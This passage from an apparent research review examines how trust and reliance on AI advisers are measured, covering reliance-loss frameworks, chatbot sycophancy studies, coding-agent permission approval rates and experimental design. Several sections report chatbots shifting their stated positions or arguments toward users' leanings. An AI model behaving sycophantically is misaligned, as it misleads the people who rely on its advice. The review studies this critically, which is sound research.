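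People in real experiments also lose accuracy by following only some of the advice. Based on the acceptance rates that Berger and colleagues estimated, people ended up with the right answer in about 18 of every 34 disagreements, but would have done so in 21 if they had switched to the advice every time. Switching equally often but at random would have given about 15 right answers, so people had some ability to recognise good advice.

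Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate people's ability to tell right advice from wrong advice from their general readiness to accept advice. They conclude that people were not good enough at telling right advice from wrong and also accepted too little advice. Neither the ability nor the readiness changed consistently across the datasets when the AI explained its answers.

In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people did a detection task with a diagnostic aid. Their performance fell furthest below the best possible when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest, which is when the aid could help most. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people see themselves and the aid as a team, so they follow some of its advice but also try to contribute.

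### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance lead to contradictions. When people using an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet most of the lost accuracy may come from accepting wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance.

The usual definitions also classify decisions by how they turned out. A doctor who accepts a recommendation with a 95% chance of being right has made a reasonable choice, even if the recommendation turns out to be wrong.

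Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and must choose one of the two. The appropriate level of reliance is the share of disagreements in which this decision-maker chooses the AI's answer. People over-rely if their switch fraction is above this level and under-rely if it is below.

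Suppose the 100 cases are images, and the 26 disagreements are over 15 sharp images and 11 blurred ones. The aid is right about all 15 sharp images but only three of the blurred ones. A rational decision-maker would take the aid's answer for every sharp image and keep the person's answer for every blurred one.

| Strategy in the 26 disagreements | Switches | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| What the person did | 13 | 89% |
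| Always follow the aid | 26 | 90% |
| Best possible with 13 switches | 13 | 93% |
| Best possible with any number of switches | 15 | 95% |

The person should have switched in 15 of the 26 disagreements (58%) but switched in only 50%, and so under-relied on the aid. This lowered accuracy by two percentage points, from 95% to 93%, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Switching in the wrong cases lowered accuracy by another four points, to 89%, which is called discrimination loss.

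To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most accuracy that combining the two sources could add over always following the better one. In this example, always following the better source gives 90% accuracy and the best possible accuracy is 95%, so each loss is divided by five points. The reliance loss is then 0.4 and the discrimination loss is 0.8.

Encouraging this person to trust the aid more would help little, because even following it every time would raise their accuracy by only one point. They would gain more from learning that the aid performs poorly on blurred images.

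#### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They relied on the AI more than they should have, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

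In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it was almost the best possible strategy. Very high agreement would have been appropriate there, even though it would have meant accepting all the AI's mistakes.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it from the start. Asking people to answer first may therefore change the behaviour that researchers use this two-step method to measure.

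Estimating the best possible accuracy is difficult when almost every case is unique. For their main results, Guo and colleagues use an upper estimate, which assumes a rational decision-maker could have known the outcome of each case. This exaggerates discrimination loss, because some mistakes were unavoidable. They report that their conclusions held when they used a more cautious estimate based on groups of similar cases.

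#### When there is no agreed right answer

All these measures require researchers to know which answers were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many real decisions have no settled goal or set of options. They describe a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is injured. The advice was accurate, but perhaps the hiker should have waited or turned back.

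Benk and Sokol say that Guo and colleagues' framework works only when the decision problem is fixed in advance. This limits its use, but most experiments that report agreement rates have fixed options and known answers. Benk and Sokol also accept that it is difficult to judge the quality of a decision without looking at its outcome.

### More agreement without better discrimination

Changes to an interface can raise both agreement and accuracy without helping people recognise mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI based its advice on both photographs and technical specifications.

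One group saw only this advice. A second also saw the AI's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. A third saw the overall advice with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three conclusions, each with an explanation.

| | Overall advice only | All conclusions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
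| Agreement rate | 64.9% | 74.1% |
| Final accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People with the fullest display followed the AI's advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Mishra and colleagues found that the differences between groups were almost what would be expected if people had simply agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

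The fourth group's agreement rate of 74.1% almost equalled the AI's accuracy of 75%. The group's behaviour would look nearly ideal by Wang and Pynadath's standard, but its members were wrong about a third of the time. They would have been wrong only a quarter of the time if they had always followed the AI.

Showing the separate conclusions made a difference only when the photographs and the specifications led to the same answer. In those cases, people followed right advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. They treated the match as evidence that the advice was right, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its two conclusions matched.

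The AI was wrong in only a quarter of the trials, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement in discrimination. Participants also never learned whether their answers were right, so they had no chance to discover which signals to ignore. Because they saw the advice from the start, the figures for following it include cases where they would have given the same answer without it.

Reported trust can show the same pattern. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes an experiment in which people compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system. Those who said they trusted the system gained more accuracy from it, but exploratory analyses suggested that they also accepted more of its mistakes. Similarly, doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high. On average, people in the face-comparison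 experiment were less accurate than the system alone, whether or not they said they trusted it.

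## Does agreement measure trust in conversational assistants and AI agents?

Agreement is harder to score in a conversation with an assistant than with a classifier, which gives one answer per case that the person's answer either matches or does not. Someone who asks an assistant whether to take a new job may receive arguments on both sides and no recommendation. They may also have had no view beforehand, so the researcher has no pre-advice choice to compare with their later one, and what they type affects what the assistant writes next. AI agents add another complication because they carry out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files or running commands, and the user approves or stops an action instead of choosing an answer.

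Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to count a user who agrees with a language model's argument for one option but chooses the other. This choice would count as a rejection in an agreement rate, although the argument may have influenced the decision. Users can also adopt part of a reply, for example by keeping a draft's structure but replacing its facts.

Counting each part separately does not remove the problem of baseline agreement. Suppose an assistant suggests ten changes to a report, four of which the writer had already planned. If the writer makes those four and two others, the acceptance rate is 60%, but the writer adopted only two of the six new suggestions.

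### Assistants that move towards the user

Language models often agree with users when the facts do not justify it, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers have measured it in very different ways. Some count agreement with false claims, and others count support for a user's political views or for their side in a personal conflict.

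Sycophancy can raise the agreement rate even when the person doesn't rely on the aid. Suppose the aid is now a chatbot, and the person who judges 100 cases, and whose unaided answers match the aid's in 74, starts each conversation by stating their answer. In 13 of the 26 disagreements, the chatbot switches to recommending the person's answer. The person never changes an answer, but the agreement rate is 87%, the same as when the person switched in 13 cases.

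Recording the person's first answer only partly solves the problem. In this example the switch fraction is correctly zero. But suppose the aid never changed its answer, and the person would switch in ten of the 26 disagreements, all cases where the aid has strong evidence. The switch fraction would be 38%. If a chatbot instead changes its answer to match the person's in 13 other cases, where its evidence is weak, only 13 disagreements remain. The person still switches in the same ten, so the switch fraction rises to 77%, although the person is no readier to take advice.

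Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured how far people and a chatbot each shifted their stated positions in a debate. They gave each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some participants debated the topic for at least ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to oppose their view, others debated with a chatbot that was also given their background, and a control group read an opposing statement. Participants rated their agreement with the proposal before and after. The researchers also had the chatbot rate its own agreement at the end, based on the conversation.

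On a five-point scale, the ordinary chatbot moved by 1.19 points on average, and the people debating with it moved by 0.87. But people in the control group moved by 0.75, so debating added only about 0.12 points, which could be due to chance. The average gap between person and chatbot fell from 3.46 points to 1.71. In 69 of the 84 debates with the ordinary chatbot, the two ended closer together without swapping sides. The chatbot moved more in 44 of these 69 debates, the person moved more in 22, and both moved equally in three.

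The chatbot's instructions placed it near the opposite end of the scale from people, so it had more room to move towards them than away from them. An assistant without an assigned view might move less. Still, a researcher who saw only the final positions could easily conclude that the chatbot had persuaded many people.

Asking users whether they or the AI moved is not a reliable solution. Jiang and colleagues' participants noticed the gap closing but underestimated the change, reporting about 29% of the scale's range when the measured change was 44%. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that people's ratings of the AI's persuasiveness did not follow the measured changes in their opinions. It also found that sycophancy made the AI seem more aligned with people's views, especially when the AI was arguing for a position.

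### Finding out who moved

A more direct test is to send an assistant the same question with opposite views attached. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did this for 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or forecasting a company's earnings. They wrote two opening messages for each task, from users who leaned opposite ways. The chatbot's first reply was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for an option if the user leaned towards that option. The users stated their leaning without arguing for it, so the difference shows how much the chatbot adapted to the leaning alone.

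Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment in which 1,510 people each did ten of the tasks. Participants said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning.

Even so, the conversations moved people away from their first leanings. The final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together after a chat than without one. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the choices to be further apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the choices were about as far apart as without a chat.

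People therefore seem to have used information that went against both their own leaning and the chatbot's overall slant. For example, someone who leans towards giving a stranger a large sum might read three arguments for doing so and one against, then give less because of the one against. A researcher who compared this choice with the chatbot's overall slant would count it as disagreement, even though the chatbot had changed the decision.

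### More trust, but the same donations

How much an assistant adapts may also explain why people can trust its advice without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with an AI chatbot, some with another participant, and some decided without advice. The experiment had 572 participants, about 150 of whom served as advisers.

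People rated the AI much more trustworthy than the human advisers, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 4.4. But average donations were £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none, and these differences could be due to chance. The AI could still have lowered donations by as much as £10, or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice. Averages can also be similar when advice leads some people to give more and others to give less.

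Among people who talked to the AI, ratings of its trustworthiness correlated at only 0.17 with how much they said the advice had changed their mind. Among people who talked to a human adviser, the correlation was 0.42.

Maier and colleagues also put the decision directly to the AI model. It gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 queries, whether they cast it as the donor or the adviser. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, however, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated the users' perspective.

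Adaptation on this scale can make the weight of advice almost meaningless. Suppose a person plans to give £30, the AI suggests £40 during the conversation, and the person gives £40. The weight of advice is 1, which looks like complete reliance. It falls to 10 ÷ 67, or 0.15, if it is calculated using the £97 that the model would have recommended without the conversation. The first figure measures how the person responded to the advice they received, and the second measures how little the model's original recommendation influenced them.

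An assistant that adapts to its users can also create a correlation between agreement and reported trust, even if nobody follows its advice. If it agrees more with some users than with others, those users may trust it more and also match its advice more often. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Sun and Wang in which a chatbot that agreed with people without flattering them gained more trust, while people's attitudes to self-driving cars stayed largely the same. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who found the AI more sycophantic also rated it as somewhat more trustworthy (r = 0.22).

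### An assistant with fixed arguments

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, avoided this problem by giving an assistant a fixed set of arguments and not telling it what users had decided. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city planning a flood barrier and decide whether to approve a budget experts had recommended to cover the project's risks. Participants then talked to the assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again. With some participants, the assistant was warm and used praise and emojis, and with some it related its explanations to their work, studies or hobbies.

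In each of the four groups, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. These figures understate the assistant's influence because more than a quarter of participants had rejected the budget from the start and so could not switch this way. Of the 291 who first approved it, 166 (57%) switched to rejecting it. Only 11 of the other 116 (9.5%) switched to approving it, which roughly indicates how often people change their answers for unrelated reasons. However, no control group reconsidered the budget without the assistant, and the assistant's replies ended by encouraging people to re-evaluate it.

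Reported trust explained only a little of the variation in who switched. After the final decision, participants rated their "competent trust" and "emotional trust" in the assistant. In a model that included both ratings, the first decision, personality and knowledge of AI, the standardized coefficient for competent trust was 0.209 (95% confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.41). One more point on the seven-point trust scale would raise the chance of switching from roughly 57% to 64%. The coefficient for emotional trust was 0.114 and could be due to chance.

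These coefficients are not correlations. The two trust scores had a correlation of about 0.77 with each other, so the model cannot easily separate their effects, and neither coefficient gives the overall relation between trust and switching. The label "competent trust" is misleading because its three items cover the assistant's honesty, lack of bias and integrity, not its ability at the task. Participants rated their trust only after deciding, so the decision may have affected the ratings.

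Reliance also differed from trust in other results from the experiment. People who said they knew more about AI reported less trust in the assistant's competence but were more likely to side with it. The neutral assistant without personalized explanations reduced confidence in the experts by 11.5 points out of 100, compared with 4.0 to 8.2 points for the other versions. Yet people switched about equally often with all four versions and reported similar trust in them.

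### Agreeing with a decision or with its reasons

A person can agree with an assistant's decision but reject its reasons, or accept its reasons but reject its decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether people prefer an adviser whose decision they agree with or one whose reasons they agree with. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For each dilemma, participants read replies from three AI advisers and chose the one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

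The researchers used the questionnaire to work out which option each person's values favoured. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, that option would be going to the party.

| Recommended option | Reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| the one the person's values favour | based on the person's values | 31% |
| the one the person's values favour | based on the competing value | 29% |
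| the opposite one | based on the person's values | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative grounded in their own values. A simpler possible explanation is that participants chose advisers by the option they recommended, not the reasons they gave. Only one adviser argued for the opposite option, so it would attract everyone who preferred that option, while everyone else had two advisers to choose between. If participants ignored the reasons and preferred the opposite option in 40% of cases, the results would be almost the same. The advisers that recommended the same option for different reasons were about equally popular, which also suggests that the reasons mattered little.

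Participants never said what they would do themselves, so the study cannot show how often they preferred the opposite option. A fourth adviser that argued for that option by appealing to the competing value would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

When participants then considered using the same advisers in new situations, they no longer preferred the one that had recommended the opposite option. They could also decline to use any adviser, and did so in 12% of choices about consulting one, 27% of choices about letting one draft a message, and 38% of choices about letting one act for them. The choices about consulting and acting concerned the same six situations, so the difference between 12% and 38% came from the adviser's role. Someone who is happy to hear an assistant's advice may therefore not trust it enough to let it act for them.

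### Accepting code and approving actions

These choices were hypothetical, but coding assistants and agents produce large records of what users actually accept. A code-completion assistant usually logs how often the programmer accepts a suggestion. Suppose a programmer accepts 30 of 100 suggestions, but soon rewrites 10 of those and was already about to type another 15. The acceptance rate is 30%, but only 5 suggestions had a lasting effect on the code. The programmer may also accept a suggestion just to look at it more closely, which is little evidence of trust.

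Approval rates for agents are much higher. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, makes before actions such as running a command. But they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Trust in the agent is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Most commands are routine, while a user may reject a competent plan because they want something else.

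Anthropic thinks many users approve permission requests out of habit, and tested how carefully people read them. A research company recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

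Habit would explain this decline, but so would growing trust, since the testers had just seen dozens of harmless requests. Anthropic reports no trust ratings that could distinguish between these explanations. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic published the results in support of letting software approve actions instead.

Approval rates can be nearly the same for people who check carefully and people who don't. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous. A careful user who rejects only the dangerous ones approves 99% of all commands, while a user who rejects only one in seven of the dangerous ones approves about 99.9%.

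#### When users stop approving each step

Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that 49.5% of people who actively used Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. About 62% had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

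Delegating in this way can lower the approval rate even if trust rises. Suppose a user approves 95 of 100 requests, including all 80 that involve routine tests. The user then lets the agent run those tests without asking. Only 20 of the next 100 actions require approval, and the user approves 15 of them. The approval rate has fallen from 95% to 75%, although the user has given the agent more freedom.

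Approval requests interrupt people's work, which gives them a reason to delegate. A programmer who must approve dozens of commands during a task may turn the requests off to concentrate, despite having doubts about the agent.

Default settings make automatic approval even harder to interpret. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in a mode where a separate program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Users who keep this default have delegated approval but may not have chosen to. Those who select the mode may trust the checking program more than the agent, or may doubt that they would read every request carefully.

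An earlier Anthropic study compared users with different amounts of experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. For people with at least 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%, according to a summary in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, but adds that some users may just be changing the default to suit their preferences. Its text also appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

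The rise may have other causes. People who distrust an agent may stop using it before their 750th session, so experienced users would seem more trusting even if nobody's trust had changed. Experienced users may also use the agent for different tasks.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The rate rose from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary. This need not mean that they trusted it less. Users who approve every step can stop a mistake by refusing permission, but once they turn off the requests, they have to interrupt the agent instead. Automatic approval and interruption can therefore increase together.

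### Alternatives for language models

Ibrahim and colleagues propose several ways to measure reliance on language models without reducing each conversation to one match or mismatch. Besides counting words and edits, researchers could compare the meaning of the model's output with that of the user's final text, sentence by sentence or paragraph by paragraph. This would detect ideas that users adopted but put in their own words. However, the two texts would also be very similar if the assistant only rephrased the user's original ideas, so researchers would still need a record of what the user thought or wrote first.

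Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking influence after every turn of a long conversation, which could show whether an early suggestion shaped later decisions. Jiang and colleagues did something similar in their debates between people and a chatbot. A language model labeled whether either side had changed position from one message to the next, and human reviewers agreed with about 90% of a sample of the labels. Both sides changed position less often as the debates went on. People also seemed more flexible during the debates than their final ratings suggested, so comparing only their first and last opinions would have missed some of the chatbot's temporary influence.

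Researchers could also record how people check a model's output, for example by opening sources or asking follow-up questions. Or they could plant errors in the output to see whether users accept the correct parts and reject the wrong ones. But as in the test with dangerous commands, a user might accept an error out of trust, haste or inattention.

When a question has no correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend looking at what happens to the user afterwards. They would count it as over-reliance if a user relied on a model and did not get the result the user wanted. For advice about careers or relationships, researchers might have to wait days or weeks to see the result. This approach covers many uses of assistants that ordinary accuracy measures leave out. But like the usual definitions of over-reliance, it can count a sensible decision as a mistake because of bad luck.

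## How should a study measure both?

A researcher should first decide whether the study is about trust, reliance or the relation between them, because only a study of the relation needs to measure both.

Vereschak and colleagues found a definition of trust in only 22 of the 83 papers they surveyed. They recommend that studies define trust because the definition determines what the experiment must include. Under Lee and See's definition, for example, participants must have something to lose. Vereschak and colleagues also suggest calling counts such as agreement "trust-related behavioral measures", so that readers do not mistake them for trust itself.

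### Choosing the cases and the aid's errors

The cases need known answers, or the researcher cannot separate good reliance from bad. They also need to produce enough disagreement between people's first answers and the advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. In one block of 40 pairs, people answered before seeing advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Their first answers matched 89% of its right predictions and 26% of its wrong ones, so the average participant disagreed with it only about six times. Only three of the 40 predictions were wrong, which is too few to measure any individual's over-reliance.

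Including more hard cases produces more disagreement but makes the task less typical. If people agree with an aid on 75% of hard cases and 95% of easy ones, a study in which 60% of cases are hard would find an agreement rate of 83%. In ordinary work, where perhaps 20% are hard, the rate would be 91%. Researchers can report agreement separately for hard and easy cases so that readers can reweight the results to match ordinary work.

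The right answers may also be less certain in hard cases. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested an AI tool with veterinary radiologists, using X-rays chosen because earlier experts had disagreed on them most. The study counted a finding as present if at least half of those experts had reported it, so some of the AI's "errors" may have been correct.

Each possible recommendation should be about equally common. In the X-ray study, the AI marked 11% of the possible findings as present, and the program set every answer to "no" by default. A radiologist who changed nothing would have agreed with the AI 89% of the time.

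Every participant should see the same number of wrong recommendations, spread evenly across the session and across easy and hard cases. Otherwise, some people will trust the aid less because they saw more of its mistakes. Vereschak and colleagues warn that an early mistake can have a lasting effect on trust and a late one can distort the final rating. They also cite evidence that an aid should be at least 60% to 70% accurate, because a less accurate one is more likely to produce distrust. They expect this threshold to be higher in fields such as medicine.

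To control the errors this closely, researchers usually have to simulate the aid or select from a real aid's output. Simulated mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. If everyone sees the errors in the same order, the effects of that order can't be separated from the results, so it is better to prepare several orders and assign people to them at random.

### Asking for an answer before the advice

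If a study records people's choices before they see the advice, it can identify matches that the advice could not have caused. These initial choices also help explain people's opinions of the advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked stocks, saw an AI's ranking and could then revise their own. Those who started further from the AI moved further towards it (r = 0.40) but judged its advice less correct (r = −0.23). Part of the first correlation is expected because they had more room to move. A researcher who did not know where people started could find that those who thought less of the advice followed it more.

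The drawback is that answering first may commit people to their answer or make them think harder. Experiments comparing the one-step and two-step procedures have produced conflicting results on how much this matters.

In the X-ray study, 19 radiologists each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 images of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions from the start (the one-step group), and eight gave their own answers before seeing them (the two-step group). Final answers agreed with the AI's 91% of the time in the one-step group and 89% in the two-step group. The gap was wider for findings the AI marked as present, which the one-step group accepted 71% of the time and the two-step group 65%. Radiologists in the two-step group changed their answers in only 5% of disagreements with the AI, and they rated it as less useful than the one-step group did.

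This fits the idea that people become committed to their first answers, though experts may also have had good reason to keep them. The difference came mainly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. The groups accepted 67% and 65% of the critical findings that the AI marked as present. They spent about the same time on each image, so there is no sign that answering first made people deliberate longer.

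Kokje and colleagues' participants completed both a one-step and a two-step block. In the two-step block, they saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted their first answer, and they then switched 44% of the time. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people were less likely to follow advice that contradicted an answer they had already given. However, they compared disagreements in the two-step block with all cases in the one-step block, including many where people would have agreed with the AI anyway. Over all 40 pairs, their figures imply that agreement was about 91% when people answered first and 89% when they did not. This is the reverse of the result for the radiologists.

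Tejeda and colleagues found little difference between a one-step experiment with 60 people and a two-step experiment with 75. Participants classified distorted pictures with one of three aids. Final accuracy with the three aids was 57%, 62% and 68% in the one-step experiment and 56%, 61% and 65% in the two-step experiment. People also seemed to rely on the aids in similar circumstances, although the researchers had to infer this from their cognitive model for the one-step experiment.

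Whether people answer before or after seeing the advice may matter more when the advice is wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty. Their judgments were less accurate if they had already seen a wrong assessment from an AI. The wrong advice misled people, but this doesn't show that answering first made them think harder, because those who answered first had not yet seen the assessment. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on food choices, in which people who answered first were less likely to go along with wrong advice.

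Given these mixed results, researchers should add a smaller one-step group, which sees the advice before answering, to a two-step study and compare final agreement. If the two groups agree with the advice at similar rates, giving a first answer probably had little effect. A control group that gets no advice avoids the problem, but it doesn't show how each person who got advice would have answered without it.

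### Measuring confidence, workload and trust

Participants should rate their confidence in each first answer before seeing the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba used a seven-point scale for this. They then showed participants the AI's prediction and explanation, and asked them to pick out the features the AI had highlighted. This check confirms that participants have read the advice, but it probably makes them study it more closely than they would at work.

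Workload changes more slowly, so one question after each block of cases is enough. Researchers should also ask about experience with the task and with similar aids. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices, who may rely on aids differently from people who know the work.

The trust questions must be about the aid in the experiment rather than AI in general. Kohn and colleagues warn that researchers new to the field often write their own questions without validating them. An established questionnaire is safer, but too long to repeat after every case. A practical compromise is to give the questionnaire before the first case and after the last, and to ask for a single trust rating after each case.

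Researchers should compare each rating with the choice in the next case, because that later choice cannot have influenced the rating. Many studies do not allow this comparison. Of the 55 studies with questionnaires that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, 22 measured trust only after people had finished using the system, and 13 measured it after each trial.

Asking people to rate their trust repeatedly may remind them to question the aid, or bore them into giving the same number each time. In *Adjust for Trust*, people switched about equally often whether or not they rated their trust, but this was tested only once, on one kind of task. Researchers can repeat the test by asking a random subset of participants for ratings only at the start and end.

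### Giving participants something to lose

Only 20 of 65 quantitative studies in Vereschak and colleagues' survey gave participants real consequences. Most used imaginary ones, such as game points or a simulated accident. In one study, participants rated the credibility of a simulated emergency evacuation at 1.5 out of 7.

Money is the simplest real consequence, but small amounts may not be enough. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. These stakes did not significantly increase how often they declined. Vereschak and colleagues say that very large payments can put people under too much pressure. They also describe another option, a short, irritating wait after each wrong answer.

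Higher stakes cost more and may make people more careful than in everyday use, so the stakes should resemble those of the setting the researcher wants to learn about. Researchers can also ask participants afterwards how much the outcome mattered to them.

### A model of switching

A single correlation cannot separate people who generally trust the aid from moments when a person trusts it more than usual. A multilevel logistic model can. It uses only the cases where the first answer differed from the recommendation, and predicts P, the probability that a person switches:

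log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a + b₁ × average trust + b₂ × momentary trust + b₃ × confidence + person + case

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of switching, which keeps P between 0 and 1. The terms on the right are:

- **a**, the starting level, which applies when all the other terms are zero.
- **Average trust**, the mean of a person's ratings during the session, minus the mean for all participants.
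- **Momentary trust**, the person's latest rating before the case, minus that person's own average.
- **Confidence**, the person's confidence in the first answer, minus the mean for all participants.
- **Person**, a varying intercept that allows some people to switch more than others for reasons the model does not include.
- **Case**, a varying intercept that allows some cases to produce more switching than others.

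Suppose a = 0, b₁ = 0.4, b₂ = 0.1 and b₃ = −0.5. An average person on an average case switches 50% of the time. Someone whose average trust is two points higher switches 69% of the time. But when the average person's trust rises two points above its usual level, their chance of switching rises only to 55%. One extra point of confidence lowers the average person's chance of switching from 50% to 38%. In this example, trust mostly helps predict who switches more often, and helps little in predicting when a given person will switch.

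Researchers need the varying intercepts because decisions by the same person, or about the same case, tend to be alike. If they treat these decisions as independent, they will overstate how certain their results are. Kokje and colleagues included both intercepts when they modelled accuracy, and found that it varied more between pairs of faces than between people (variances of 1.82 and 0.75).

The model also needs enough switches to give a precise estimate. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) used a similar model for people who classified news articles with an AI's help. Detailed explanations were associated with 3.23 times the odds of switching, but only 51 decisions changed, so the 95% confidence interval was wide (1.47 to 7.11).

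Including whether the aid was right in the previous case makes the trust coefficients easier to interpret, since a recent success could raise both trust and switching. Adding a varying slope also helps, because it lets momentary trust matter more for some people than for others. Even with both additions, the coefficient for average trust does not show that trust causes switching, because the average includes ratings that people gave after many of their choices.

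### How many people?

Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of people needed to detect a correlation r is approximately:

people = (2.80 ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. A study needs about 347 people to detect a correlation of 0.15, the average in Patton's review, and 85 to detect one of 0.30. With 17 people, as in the study of army aviators, researchers can reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.63. The median study in Vereschak and colleagues' survey had 48 participants, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.39 if all of them are analysed together.

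The r in this formula is the correlation researchers expect to observe after noise has weakened it. In the earlier example with 20 cases per person, r was 0.31 for the agreement rate and 0.36 for the switch fraction. A study would need about 80 people to detect the correlation using the agreement rate and 59 using the switch fraction, so recording people's choices before they see the advice can reduce the sample needed by about a quarter.

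More cases per person make each person's score less noisy, but they do not make up for having too few people. If 17 people judge 1,000 cases each, a correlation across people still has only 17 data points. To detect the effect of momentary trust, researchers need both enough people and enough disagreements from each person. The formula does not cover this case, so they should simulate data from the multilevel model and count how often the analysis finds the effect.

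### A complete study plan

Suppose a team wants to know whether the agreement rate can replace a trust questionnaire for an aid that answers science questions. The team tests two-answer questions until it has 60 that people get right about 70% of the time. The aid is right on 45 of them. If people's errors are independent of the aid's, each person will disagree with the aid on about 24 questions. The aid will be right on about 13 or 14 of these and the person on the rest.

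The questions come in three blocks of 20. The aid gives five wrong recommendations in each block, but none in the first three questions of the session. The team prepares several question orders and balances the two answer options. For each question, participants choose an answer, rate their confidence, see the recommendation and choose again. They then learn the right answer and rate their trust in the aid from 0 to 10. They also complete an established trust questionnaire before the first question and after the last, and rate their workload after each block.

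Participants gain 20 cents for each right final answer and lose 20 cents for each wrong one. Someone who is right 75% of the time earns a bonus of $6.

The main group has 350 people, enough to detect a correlation of 0.15. Another 100 see the recommendation from the start, and 100 more follow the main procedure but skip the rating after each question. If willingness to switch varies as much as in the earlier worked example, the team could detect differences of about four percentage points in agreement and eight in the switch fraction between either smaller group and the main group. It could miss a two-point difference like the one between the groups of radiologists. At $6 each, bonuses for all 550 people would cost $3,300.

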